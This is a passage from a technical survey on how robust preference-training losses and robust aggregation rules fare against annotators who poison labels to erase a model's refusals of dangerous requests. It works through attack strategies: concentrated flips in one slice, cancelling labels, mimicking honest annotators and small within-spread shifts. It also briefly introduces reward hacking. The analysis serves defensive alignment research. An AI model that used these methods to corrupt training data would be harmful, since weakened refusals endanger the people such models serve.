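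The developer therefore needs to know which slice the attacker has targeted and how badly. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the rate is known, and suggest using cross-validation in practice to choose the rate that works best on held-out data. This gives one rate for the whole dataset, and only 5% of the evidence for it would come from the targeted slice. An audit could find the slice, but the developer could then relabel the pairs, which is simpler than changing the loss.

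The theoretical guarantee also concerns only reward averaged over all prompts, so a model can do well on that average while failing on one small class of requests.

### Losses that limit the effect of surprising labels

Two other methods do without an estimated flip rate. Wu and colleagues designed Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", with the loss

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(g_i)^{1/\beta'}\right)$$

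where $N$ is the number of pairs. During training, each pair's push is multiplied by $\sigma(g_i)^{1/\beta'}$ and divided by the average of that quantity over the dataset. Labels that the model considers unlikely therefore count for less. The setting $\beta'$ controls how much less: Wu and colleagues describe 0.5 as a conservative choice and 2 as a risk-tolerant one, and very large values bring back ordinary DPO. They assume that a limited reweighting of the recorded pairs can bring the dataset close to a clean one. They call this optimising for the worst case, although the formula in fact favours the reweighting under which the recorded labels look most plausible.

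This loss strengthens the majority in each slice. If each margin can vary freely and $\beta'$ is 2, the best-fitting margin is twice that of DPO, so the slice with 40% flips would have a margin of 0.81. If $\beta'$ is 1 or below, the margin has no upper limit as long as honest labels are in the majority.

However, the model may take a long time to reach that higher margin. Suppose it has learned the other 95% of the data and assigns each of those labels a probability of 0.95, while the contested slice is still at a margin of zero. With $\beta' = 0.5$, each pair in the slice gets only about 29% of the average pair's weight. The weighting is meant to suppress mistakes, but here it down-weights every label in the slice, including the honest ones. A developer who trains only briefly could lose more from this than they would gain from the higher eventual margin.

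Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare exceptions. Their method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the margin of each pair, so that the probability of the recorded label becomes

$$\sigma(r_w - r_l + \delta_i)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A correction can explain away a label that the reward model would otherwise have to fit. To keep corrections rare, the loss charges $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for each one. For a given reward model, the best correction is

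$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - (r_w - r_l),\ 0\right\}$$

R3M does not correct labels that fit the current scores well. For the rest, the correction holds the size of the gradient on the margin at exactly $\lambda$, so an absurd label has no more effect than a mildly surprising one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the slice with 40% flipped labels would settle at a margin of 2.64. R3M also works with DPO, and unlike Dr. DPO, it does not let the weight of a contested pair fall towards zero.

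R3M's assumption about corrupted labels is closer to an attack than a random flip rate is. Bukharin and colleagues allow the corruption to be arbitrary and mention malicious annotators. But their proof requires corrupted labels to be sparse, meaning that their number grows more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't cover an attacker who always controls 2% of the labels. The proof also bounds only the squared error in the margins averaged over the whole dataset. If training lost a margin of 2 throughout a slice that makes up 5% of the data, the squared error there would be 4, but the average would rise by only 0.2. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that R3M protects the slice, though the update rule might do so in practice. In the language experiments, R3M outperformed ordinary DPO when training Llama 2 7B on dialogue and summaries with randomly flipped labels.

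### How Hölder-DPO reduces the influence of implausible labels

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a stricter standard. They want a sufficiently implausible label to have no effect at all, where earlier methods only limited the damage. To test for this they use the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. Let $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that training arrives at when a share $\epsilon$ of the data consists of flipped pairs. The influence function is the rate at which those parameters start to move as flipped pairs enter a clean dataset:

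$$\text{IF} = \left|\frac{\partial\theta^*(\epsilon)}{\partial\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

With DPO and similar losses, flipped pairs influence training through their average gradient, calculated with the model trained on clean data. A loss is redescending if this influence falls to zero as the probability that the clean model assigns to the flipped label approaches zero.

In ordinary DPO, the influence of a very implausible label does not fall to zero. If a clean model is 99% sure that the refusal is better, a label for compliance pushes with strength 0.99, and this strength approaches 1 as the model becomes more certain. The limit is $1-\varepsilon$ for conservative DPO and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for robust DPO, which is larger than DPO's. Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that Dr. DPO fails as well, but their proof appears to contain an error. It divides the weight of each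 flipped pair by the average over flipped pairs only, whereas the Dr. DPO loss divides by the average over the whole dataset. With the correct average, the influence of a very implausible label falls to zero.

#### The loss and its assumption

Ordinary DPO can be understood as fitting the model's predicted preferences to the recorded ones by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. That measure is very sensitive to outliers. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with a member of the Hölder family of divergences, which Kanamori and Fujisawa (2018), in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, introduced for general statistical estimation. The family includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the case $\gamma = 0$, along with two measures that statisticians use for robust estimation.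 Hölder-DPO uses one of these, the density power divergence, because it also makes it possible to estimate the share of bad labels. Writing $p_i = \sigma(g_i)$ for the probability that the model assigns to a recorded label, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-(1+\gamma)\,p_i^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p_i^{1+\gamma}\right]$$

In the theoretical analysis, the influence of a flipped pair is its DPO gradient multiplied by $p^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 2$, the value used in most of the experiments, the false label with a probability of 1% has a weight of about 0.0001 instead of 0.99.

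The argument depends on a tail-contamination assumption. Close to the true solution, the average of $p^{\gamma}$ over flipped pairs must be nearly zero, so a well-trained model must assign false labels very low probability. A false label on the poison-gas pair would satisfy this. On the MultiPref question about physically disciplining a pet, honest annotators might split six to four. A false label for the less popular answer would then have a probability of about 0.4, and its factor of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ is far from zero. The assumption is weakest on borderline requests, which are also where an attacker can most easily pass for an honest annotator.

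The loss that developers would actually run behaves a little differently from the theory. Its second term should be an integral over all possible data, which is too hard to compute, so Fujisawa and colleagues approximate it with the training pairs and list this coarse approximation as a limitation. Differentiating the practical loss gives each label a push of

$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2$$

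With $\gamma = 2$ this is $6p^2(1-p)^2$, which is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$. An honest label and a false label on the same pair therefore always produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions, and the net gradient follows the more common label. In the slice with 40% flips, the margin for refusing would keep growing as long as training continued.

#### Experiments with random flips

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on 10,000 film-review pairs with GPT-2 Large, flipping between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. Models trained with Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than those trained with the other losses at every noise level, and their reward fell only slightly as the noise increased. The researchers also trained Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a cleaned version of Anthropic's HH data and had a GPT-4 model judge the answers. The judge preferred Phi-2's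 answers to GPT-4's own reference answers more than half the time only when Phi-2 was trained with Hölder-DPO rather than one of the other losses.

They then moved to larger models and a multilingual dialogue dataset, OASST1, with 40% of the training labels flipped.

| Loss | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
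| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The order fits the formulas. When flips are random, unflipped labels are the majority in nearly every part of the dataset, so a loss that amplifies the local majority should do well. The results are weaker evidence about a targeted attack, because none of these experiments concentrated the flips on one topic.

### Finding and removing suspect labels

A model trained with Hölder-DPO can also help find mislabelled pairs. If the loss ignores flipped pairs, the model fits only the clean share of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues represent that share with a scaling factor and derive a formula for it. The estimated share of mislabelled pairs is one minus this factor. The raw formula cannot give a clean share below 100%, so they multiply its result by the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded labels. They then rank the pairs by the probability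 of their recorded labels and mark the lowest ones as mislabelled, up to the estimated number.

This worked well on film reviews when few labels were wrong, but the estimates levelled off once more than about 20% were. With 40% of labels flipped and $\gamma = 2$, the method estimated that 23.7% were flipped, and 92.9% of the pairs it marked really were. Removing the marked pairs would leave a dataset with about 24% false labels. In a slice with the same mix, the best-fitting DPO margin would rise from 0.41 to about 1.18. Setting $\gamma$ to 6 raised the estimate to 41.2% but lowered precision to 83.3%.

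The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's original HH data, with no artificial flips, were wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' ten reward models disagreed with the annotator on a similar share of pairs, a quarter on average. After Fujisawa and colleagues removed the suspect pairs, every loss they tested produced a better model. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

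The removed pairs are more worrying for safety than that result suggests. The team noticed that many of the prompts were requests a model should refuse, but both answers provided information anyway. In the two examples they print, one about taking cocaine and one about hiding a camera or tracker among someone's belongings, the annotator had preferred the slightly less informative answer. Fujisawa and colleagues argue that the more informative answer should have been preferred for its helpfulness, so they count the labels as flipped.

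The annotators' choices look reasonable if judged by harm. Both answers in each example comply to some extent, so neither example is a refusal pair, but each label still teaches the related lesson of giving less help with a harmful request. The cleaning step discarded these labels with no attacker involved. Two examples and an informal observation cannot show how often this happens, and the paper doesn't report how removing the labels affected refusals. A model could score better on GPT-4's overall judgement of answer quality while becoming slightly more willing to help with harmful requests.

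### When honest labels become the outliers

A method that treats implausible labels as bad works only if the model is right about what is plausible. If an attacker controls what the model learns about a slice, the honest labels there could become the outliers. None of these papers tests that case, but their formulas imply what would happen. The table gives the best-fitting margin for refusing in a slice whose pairs all share one margin, assuming the rest of the dataset doesn't affect it.

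| Loss | What its designers assume about bad labels | 40% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No allowance for them | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Conservative DPO, set to 2% | Random flips at one rate | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Robust DPO, set to 2% | Random flips at one known rate below 50% | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | Limited reweighting can recover clean data | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Arbitrary but sparse outliers | 2.64 | −2.64 |
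| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | Fewer than half, and very implausible | No upper limit | No lower limit |

The losses that best protect against a minority of flipped labels also do the most damage when most labels are flipped. With ordinary DPO, an attacker who flips 60% of the labels in the slice produces only a mild preference for compliance, because the gradient from the honest labels grows as the model moves away from them. Hölder-DPO removes this correction, so the margin keeps falling and the honest labels become less and less likely under the model. The detection step would then mark them as mistakes, and an attack meant only to suppress the lesson could end up reversing it.

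At exactly 50%, every loss in the table allows a margin of zero. The cleaning step could then also discount the slice. Suppose again that the contested slice makes up 5% of the data, and that the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to labels in the slice and 0.95 to all others. The Hölder-DPO formula would estimate that 1.7% of all labels were wrong, and the lowest-ranked 1.7% would all come from the slice. The developer would delete about a third of the slice's pairs, and honest and false labels would be equally likely to be deleted.

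A starting model's lean towards compliance does not initially weaken honest refusal labels, because DPO measures margins relative to the reference model and so gives each label a starting probability of 0.5. The lean can matter later, if training on other topics lowers the slice's margin through shared features. If the predicted preference for refusing falls to 10% and $\gamma$ is 2, labels in the slice push with only 13% of their initial strength, so an honest majority could still recover the lesson, but slowly. With $\gamma$ at 4 and the preference at the same 10%, each false label would push 81 times as hard as each honest one, and an honest majority of 60% would lose. In the film-review experiment with 40% random flips, the best reward came at $\gamma = 6$, so tuning on random noise could lead a developer to choose a setting that is riskier under attack.

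The reference model may also learn from the false labels directly. Fujisawa and colleagues train it on the preferred answers alone. A developer who did this with poisoned data would teach the model to imitate the compliant answers that the attacker marked as better. A margin of zero would then preserve that behaviour.

One can reply to these objections by citing the assumptions that Fujisawa and colleagues state: fewer than half of the labels are flipped, and the majority opinion in the training data is correct. They consider it reasonable to treat the majority as correct for tasks such as reducing toxicity, where most people share a standard, but inappropriate where minority opinions deserve weight. Most people also share a standard for refusing plainly dangerous requests. But the formulas respond to the majority label among similar pairs, which an attacker can control without flipping close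 to half of the labels in the dataset. For example, flipping 60% of the labels in a slice that makes up 5% of the data changes only 3% of all the labels.

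## Theory of robust aggregation and its limits

Under a noise-robust loss, a label's influence depends on how plausible it is, regardless of who supplied it. Robust aggregation instead computes one vector from each contributor's data and merges the vectors. The theory guarantees that a minority of attackers cannot wreck a model, but not that the model will learn a lesson taught by only a minority of honest contributors. Some common rules erase such a lesson even when nobody is attacking.

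### The Byzantine setting and four robust rules

In distributed learning, $n$ workers hold their own training data and a central server holds the model. At each step, every worker uses its data to compute a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should change, and the server combines the gradients into one update. Up to $f$ workers are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines success as reaching a model at which the honest workers' average gradient is close to zero. No method can guarantee this if half or more of the workers are Byzantine.

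A server that takes the plain mean is at the mercy of a single worker, who can drag it anywhere by sending a large enough vector. Researchers have proposed many alternatives:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the workers' values separately for each number in the vector.
- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each number and averages the rest.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each vector to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps the one vector with the smallest total.
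- Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous update, and shortens any worker's deviation from it that exceeds a radius $\tau$. The result is

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

### One coordinate that stands for refusal

Suppose one number in the vector controls how strongly the model refuses requests about poisons. Six of ten contributors send 1 because their labels train the model to refuse these requests, and four send 0 because their labels don't affect this behaviour. An attacker then takes over two of the six. In the table, every rule is set to allow for two attackers, and centred clipping starts from 0 with a radius of 1.

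| Rule | No attack | Two of the six send 0 | Two send −1 | Two send −100 | Only two of ten ever send 1, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −19.6 | 0.2 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Krum | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 (tie) | 0 or 1 (tie) | 0 |
| Centred clipping | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The robust rules work as intended when attackers send −100. But by sending 0, an ordinary value, the two attackers can damage the median more than the mean. An annotator could produce that 0 by labelling half of their refusal pairs one way and half the other, so that the labels cancel out.

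The target is 0.5, the average of the eight remaining honest contributors. When the attackers send 0, the mean is off by 0.1, the trimmed mean by 0.17 and the median by 0.5. When they flip all their labels and send −1, the mean is off by 0.3 and the trimmed mean still by 0.17, so trimming helps against this cruder attack.

In the last column, all ten contributors are honest, but only two saw a refusal pair. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0 because they treat those two, the only contributors who taught the lesson, as outliers.

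### The breakdown point and the robustness coefficient

An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad contributions that can push its output arbitrarily far from the honest values. A single bad contributor can do this to the mean, but moving the median that far requires half the contributors to be bad. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end fails once three attackers act together.

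Two attackers in ten are well below the median's breakdown point, yet they moved the refusal coordinate from 1 to 0. They could do this because 0 lies within the range of the honest values. A high breakdown point rules out absurd results but doesn't guarantee that a particular lesson survives. Even this limited guarantee weakens when honest workers hold different data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that the breakdown point is then below one half, using a model in which honest workers may disagree more when their average gradient is larger.

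The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ measures how far a rule can miss before it breaks down. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues call a rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ contributors,

$$\|F(x_1,\ldots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the set. The server doesn't know who is honest, so the inequality has to hold for any group that might be. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance among honest contributors. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.33 for two attackers in ten. The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks towards zero as attackers become rarer, but the proven coefficients for the median and Krum do not.

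The inequality limits the total error across the whole vector, so a rule can satisfy it and still lose one lesson. Suppose the vector has 1,000 coordinates, each with a variance of 0.25 among honest contributors. A rule with a $\kappa$ of 0.1 may then have a total squared error of up to 25. Setting a refusal coordinate to zero when its honest average is 0.5 adds only 0.25 to that total.

### Why honest differences limit every rule

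Suppose a server receives six 0s and four 1s and is told that two contributors are lying. If two of the 0s are false, the honest average is 0.5. If two of the 1s are false, it is 0.25. The messages are identical in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is off by at least 0.125 in at least one of them. The problem would not arise if all honest contributors had sent the same value.

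The same reasoning explains the last column of the table. When eight contributors send exactly 0, those eight might be the honest ones, and the variance among them is zero. The definition then allows no error, so every rule that is robust to two attackers in ten must return 0. Centred clipping with a fixed radius returns 0.2 only because it does not meet the definition. If the other two contributors were attackers, they would have moved the result from 0 to 0.2.

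More training does not remove the error. Allouah and colleagues show that the squared honest gradient at the final model can stay as high as $4\kappa G^2$, where $G^2$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients. They also show that no method can guarantee a value below the order of $(f/n)G^2$.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that some robust aggregation rules suppressed lessons from honest workers. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 workers and no attackers, and made each successive digit rarer. When every worker held similar data, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy. When the workers' data differed, the plain mean and centred clipping stayed at about 99%, while Krum fell to 90%, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) to 83% and the coordinate-wise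 median to 80%. According to the paper, accuracies at this level correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest, so overall accuracy largely hid the loss of most classes.

The two main remedies both average some vectors together before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues randomly group the vectors into small buckets and aggregate the bucket averages. With buckets of two, the variance between honest inputs halves, but one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can double. Nearest neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included. With mixing, the median in the refusal example would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 under attack, instead of from 1 to 0. When only two of ten contributors carry the lesson, the median still returns 0 after mixing,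 as the definition requires.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) also point out that after a server removes suspected attackers, the remaining workers may hold too few examples of some classes, and equal weights do not correct this. Their method learns the weights together with the model, and did better than existing rules on very uneven data. But it favours workers whose gradients point the same way as the others', and gives a set number of workers no weight. Those workers might well include the two contributors with a rare lesson.

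### The cost of assuming too many attackers

A developer has to tell most robust rules how many attackers to expect. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out what a wrong guess costs. If a rule can handle $f'$ attackers and the true number is $f \le f'$, its robustness coefficient satisfies

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f'}{n-f-f'}$$

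The refusal example shows where the bound comes from. A rule built for $f'$ attackers must return 0 whenever $n-f'$ contributors send 0. If the other $f'$ contributors are honest and all send 1, the true average is $f'/(n-f)$. The squared error divided by the honest variance is then $f'/(n-f-f')$. With ten honest contributors and a rule built for two attackers, this is 2/8, or 0.25. In the last column of the table, the trimmed mean returned 0 instead of 0.2. Its squared error of 0.04 divided by the variance of 0.16 is also 0.25, so that column is the worst case for this rule.

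If five of 100 contributors are attackers, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 0.06 when the developer guesses the number of attackers correctly, 0.27 when the guess is 20, and 0.73 when it is 40. Chen and colleagues prove that Krum combined with nearest neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of 84 of this bound, and that the trained model's error grows in proportion to the bound. The guess also sets how large an honest minority the rule can ignore completely, so a rule chosen to handle 20 attackers can erase any lesson taught by 20 people or fewer.

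Underestimating the number of attackers can be far worse in theory, because the error may have no limit. If the trimmed mean drops only one value at each end and two attackers send −100, the refusal coordinate becomes −12.1. This requires attackers to be able to send such extreme values. If they can only reduce their value from 1 to 0, dropping one value at each end gives 0.375, which is closer to the honest average of 0.5 than the 0.33 from dropping two.

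### How far annotators resemble workers

Annotators resemble Byzantine workers in that the developer does not know how many are hostile, hostile ones may collude, and honest ones differ from one another. A developer who has recorded which annotator gave each label could compute a gradient from each annotator's labels and combine the gradients with any of these rules.

However, each annotator supplies very little data. The average in HelpSteer3-Preference is roughly 20 to 30 votes per person. If one class of dangerous request made up 1% of such a dataset and the vendor assigned pairs at random, only about 22% of people with 25 votes each would see even one pair from it. For a rare lesson, the column in which two of ten contributors send 1 is therefore close to typical. Labels on other topics would also move the refusal coordinate a little, so the other eight values would scatter around zero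 instead of equalling it.

Each pair also has few annotators. Federated learning, a form of distributed learning, has a similar problem because the server often consults only some of its workers (called clients) in each round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) shows that small samples will sometimes contain a hostile majority even if attackers are rare overall. If 10% of annotators are hostile and each pair gets three of them, attackers hold the majority on 2.8% of pairs. The paper's conservative condition would require about 30 annotators per pair to ensure, with 99% confidence, that attackers hold the majority on none of 10,000 pairs. A hostile majority does less damage here than in federated learning because it decides only one pair's label, while one bad round in federated learning can ruin the shared model.

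*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) avoids the sampling problem by having the server reuse the last message from every client it did not consult, so that attackers' messages remain a minority of the total. This method can't be applied directly to preference labels, because an annotator who never saw a pair has no earlier vote on it to reuse. The nearest equivalent is to judge annotators by their votes on other pairs.

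Two recent methods do this for preference data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, then uses the reliability scores to scale the training updates. According to the paper, very few public datasets have several annotations per sample, which limits how widely such methods can be tested. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator a signed trust score, so that training reverses the votes of someone who is consistently wrong. According to that paper, the method can learn the opposite of the intended reward if consistently wrong annotators outnumber the rest, and reversing a dissenter's votes may override a legitimate minority view.

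A single reliability score per annotator can miss a suppression attack. An attacker who flips the label on every refusal pair and labels everything else honestly will look 95% reliable if refusals are 5% of their work. A separate score for each topic would expose the pattern, but with 25 votes per person, each score would be based on very little data.

The theory also assumes that the average of the honest workers' gradients is the right target. Workers' data may differ, but each honest gradient is treated as an accurate summary of that worker's data. If some ratings express no real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, part of the honest average is noise. However, a developer can read any suspicious pair and have someone else label it, which a federated server can't do because it never sees its workers' data.

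### When the plain mean does better

Annotators who control only labels cannot send arbitrary vectors, and this changes which rule is best. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study workers who follow the training procedure exactly but have false labels on any share of their data. Their analysis uses two distances from the honest average gradient: $\xi$ is the largest distance of any honest worker and $A$ is the largest distance of any poisoned one. If a share $\delta$ of workers is poisoned, the error that remains after long training is at most of the order of

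$$\rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule}, \qquad \delta^2A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}$$

Here $\rho$ plays a similar role to $\kappa$, and for $\delta$ below one third it cannot be less than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. The first bound depends on how much honest workers differ, because a robust rule may discard honest contributions that look unusual. The second depends on how much harm false labels can do. $A$ has no limit in the Byzantine setting, which makes the mean useless there, but it is finite with false labels. For softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is of the same order as $\xi$ when each honest worker holds a different class. In that case, no rule that ignores workers' identities can achieve a bound of lower order than $\delta^2\xi^2$, which the mean achieves. The trimmed mean's bound is $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. With constants omitted and $\xi$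 set to 1, the bounds for the mean and trimmed mean are 0.010 and 0.016 when 10% of workers are poisoned, and 0.16 and 4 when 40% are.

Their experimental results are more mixed. In one set of experiments, ten workers trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, and one of them relabelled each digit $b$ as $9-b$ on some or all of its data. LFighter, a defence designed for label flips, groups similar gradients and discards the groups that look poisoned.

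| Honest workers' data | Poisoned worker's labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Very different | None | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Very different | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| Extremely different | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| Extremely different | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 81.6% |

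With extremely different data, the trimmed mean scored 14 percentage points below the mean even when no labels were flipped. The attack lowered the mean's score by about 9 points and the trimmed mean's by about 7, so most of the gap between them came from discarding honest data. But in the third row LFighter scored 11 points above the mean, so the mean is a poor choice against a strong attack when a specialised defence can still identify the attacker. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when honest data are sufficiently different, or when the poisoned gradients deviate no further than honest ones do.

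In another set of experiments, each worker held all the examples of one digit. The mean did best, but every rule did worse than training without an attack. No rule could have fully closed the gap, because the poisoned worker had the only examples of its digit. A small group of annotators would be in the same position as that worker if they were the only ones qualified to label a language.

Standard preference training gives every label equal weight, so it is closer to the mean than to any robust rule. These results suggest that a developer worried about rare lessons should hesitate to replace it with a median or trimmed mean. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured overall accuracy on images and the attacker aimed to do general damage, not to remove one class.

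### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

The most effective attacks on robust rules avoid sending outliers. Suppose eight honest contributors send refusal values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.6, and two attackers both send 0.3. The attackers' values are identical to that of the honest contributor who sent 0.3. The mean falls to 0.54, the median to 0.55 and the trimmed mean to 0.52. A single shift this small hardly matters, but the attackers can repeat it in the same direction at every step.

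Otsuka and colleagues explain that a robust rule alone cannot stop this kind of attack, because the server can't distinguish a small deliberate shift from the random noise in honest gradients. The standard remedy is momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging over many steps removes most of the random noise but preserves a consistent push, so the attackers begin to stand out. It doesn't help when honest contributors differ for lasting reasons. An annotator who is sincerely more permissive than the others will still look permissive after a thousand labels, and so will an attacker who imitates one.

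Karimireddy and colleagues describe an attack called mimic, in which all the attackers copy one honest worker. This gives that worker's data too much influence and everyone else's too little, and no filter can distinguish the copies from the original. With 5 attackers among 25 workers holding different data, accuracy at recognising digits fell to 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, but stayed at about 92% under centred clipping and 93% under the plain mean. When all workers held similar data, accuracy was at least 90% under every rule. In a preference dataset, the equivalent would be several accounts that copy an honest annotator whose labels contain little information about refusals.

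Fairness poisoning comes closest to suppression in its aim. The attacker keeps a model's overall accuracy normal while making it treat one group of people worse than another. In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for banks that train a shared credit model. Each bank reports an unfairness score $F$ between 0 and 1, and the server weights that bank's update in proportion to $\eta - F$, where $\eta$ is slightly above 1. With $\eta$ at 1.01, a bank with a score of 0.85 alongside two with 0.22 would get about 9% of the total weight instead of a third. Because $\eta$ is above 1, no bank's weight reaches zero, so the server never completely excludes any bank's customers.

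On data about Taiwanese credit card holders, the rule cut a stealthy attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with weighting every bank equally. The rule relies on banks reporting their scores honestly, and it gives no protection when the honest banks are already unfair, because the attacker then doesn't stand out.

A developer doing preference training could adapt the idea by scoring each group of annotators on how well a model trained on their labels refuses dangerous requests. Because the developer holds the labels, it could compute the scores itself and wouldn't need to rely on honest reports. But it would have to know in advance which lesson to measure, and an attacker could target a lesson the developer doesn't measure.

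### Labellers who misreport to get their way

Economists approach manipulation through incentives. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to $k$ labellers who each have their own reward function and want the final model to score well on it. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across all labellers.

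Existing methods are open to manipulation, and in the worst case a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In one of the paper's examples, labeller 1 cares only about a first feature and labeller 2 only about a second. Answer $a$ scores 0.5 on both features, and answer $b$ scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both labellers are honest, the developer picks $a$, which has an average reward of 0.5 against 0.375 for $b$. Labeller 1 can do better by pretending to dislike the second feature as much as labeller 2 likes it. The two reports on that feature then cancel out, the developer picks $b$, and labeller 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This is the same kind of cancellation as with refusal pairs, and labeller 1 caused it alone by opposing a lesson they had no real view on.

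Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, can do $k$ times worse than the best model, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, such a method can guarantee at most a tenth of the best achievable average reward. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

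They therefore settle for a rule under which lying gains very little, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It fits a separate reward function to each labeller's comparisons and draws a margin of uncertainty around each fit. It then takes the coordinate-wise median across labellers and picks the model that does best under the least favourable median within those margins. The most that a labeller can gain by lying is of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is now the number of comparisons per labeller, provided those comparisons cover the features well. If labellers are honest, the shortfall from the best model is of the order of

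$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding labellers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so a developer who doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant. With 25 comparisons per person and a realistic number of features, neither guarantee would be very informative. The proof also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that a model can change on any one feature without changing on the others. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for refusals, because changing whether a model refuses one kind of request would probably also change whether it refuses similar ones.

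Even if these conditions held, the guarantee would offer limited protection against suppression. It covers a labeller acting alone, but not a group that coordinates its reports. An attacker who truly wants the model to comply can also push for compliance without lying, by reporting that preference. And because the rule takes a median, it can ignore a minority's preferences. The first term of the bound shrinks only if the median opinion approaches the average as the group grows. If two labellers in ten care about a refusal and the other eight are indifferent, the median weight on that refusal is zero, however many labellers the developer adds in the same proportion.

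## Theory and experiments on penalising reward uncertainty

Some developers limit a reward model's influence by lowering its scores for answers where those scores are uncertain. An attacker might try to exploit this penalty by making the scores for refusals more uncertain. This is mathematically possible, because the penalty can push a refusal below the compliant answer even when the refusal has the higher average score. But conflicting labels are a poor way to create the kind of uncertainty that most of these penalties measure, and they may create it in the compliant answer's score instead.

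### Why training penalises uncertain rewards

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some unfamiliar answers far too highly. Reinforcement learning tends to find those answers, so the scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking.

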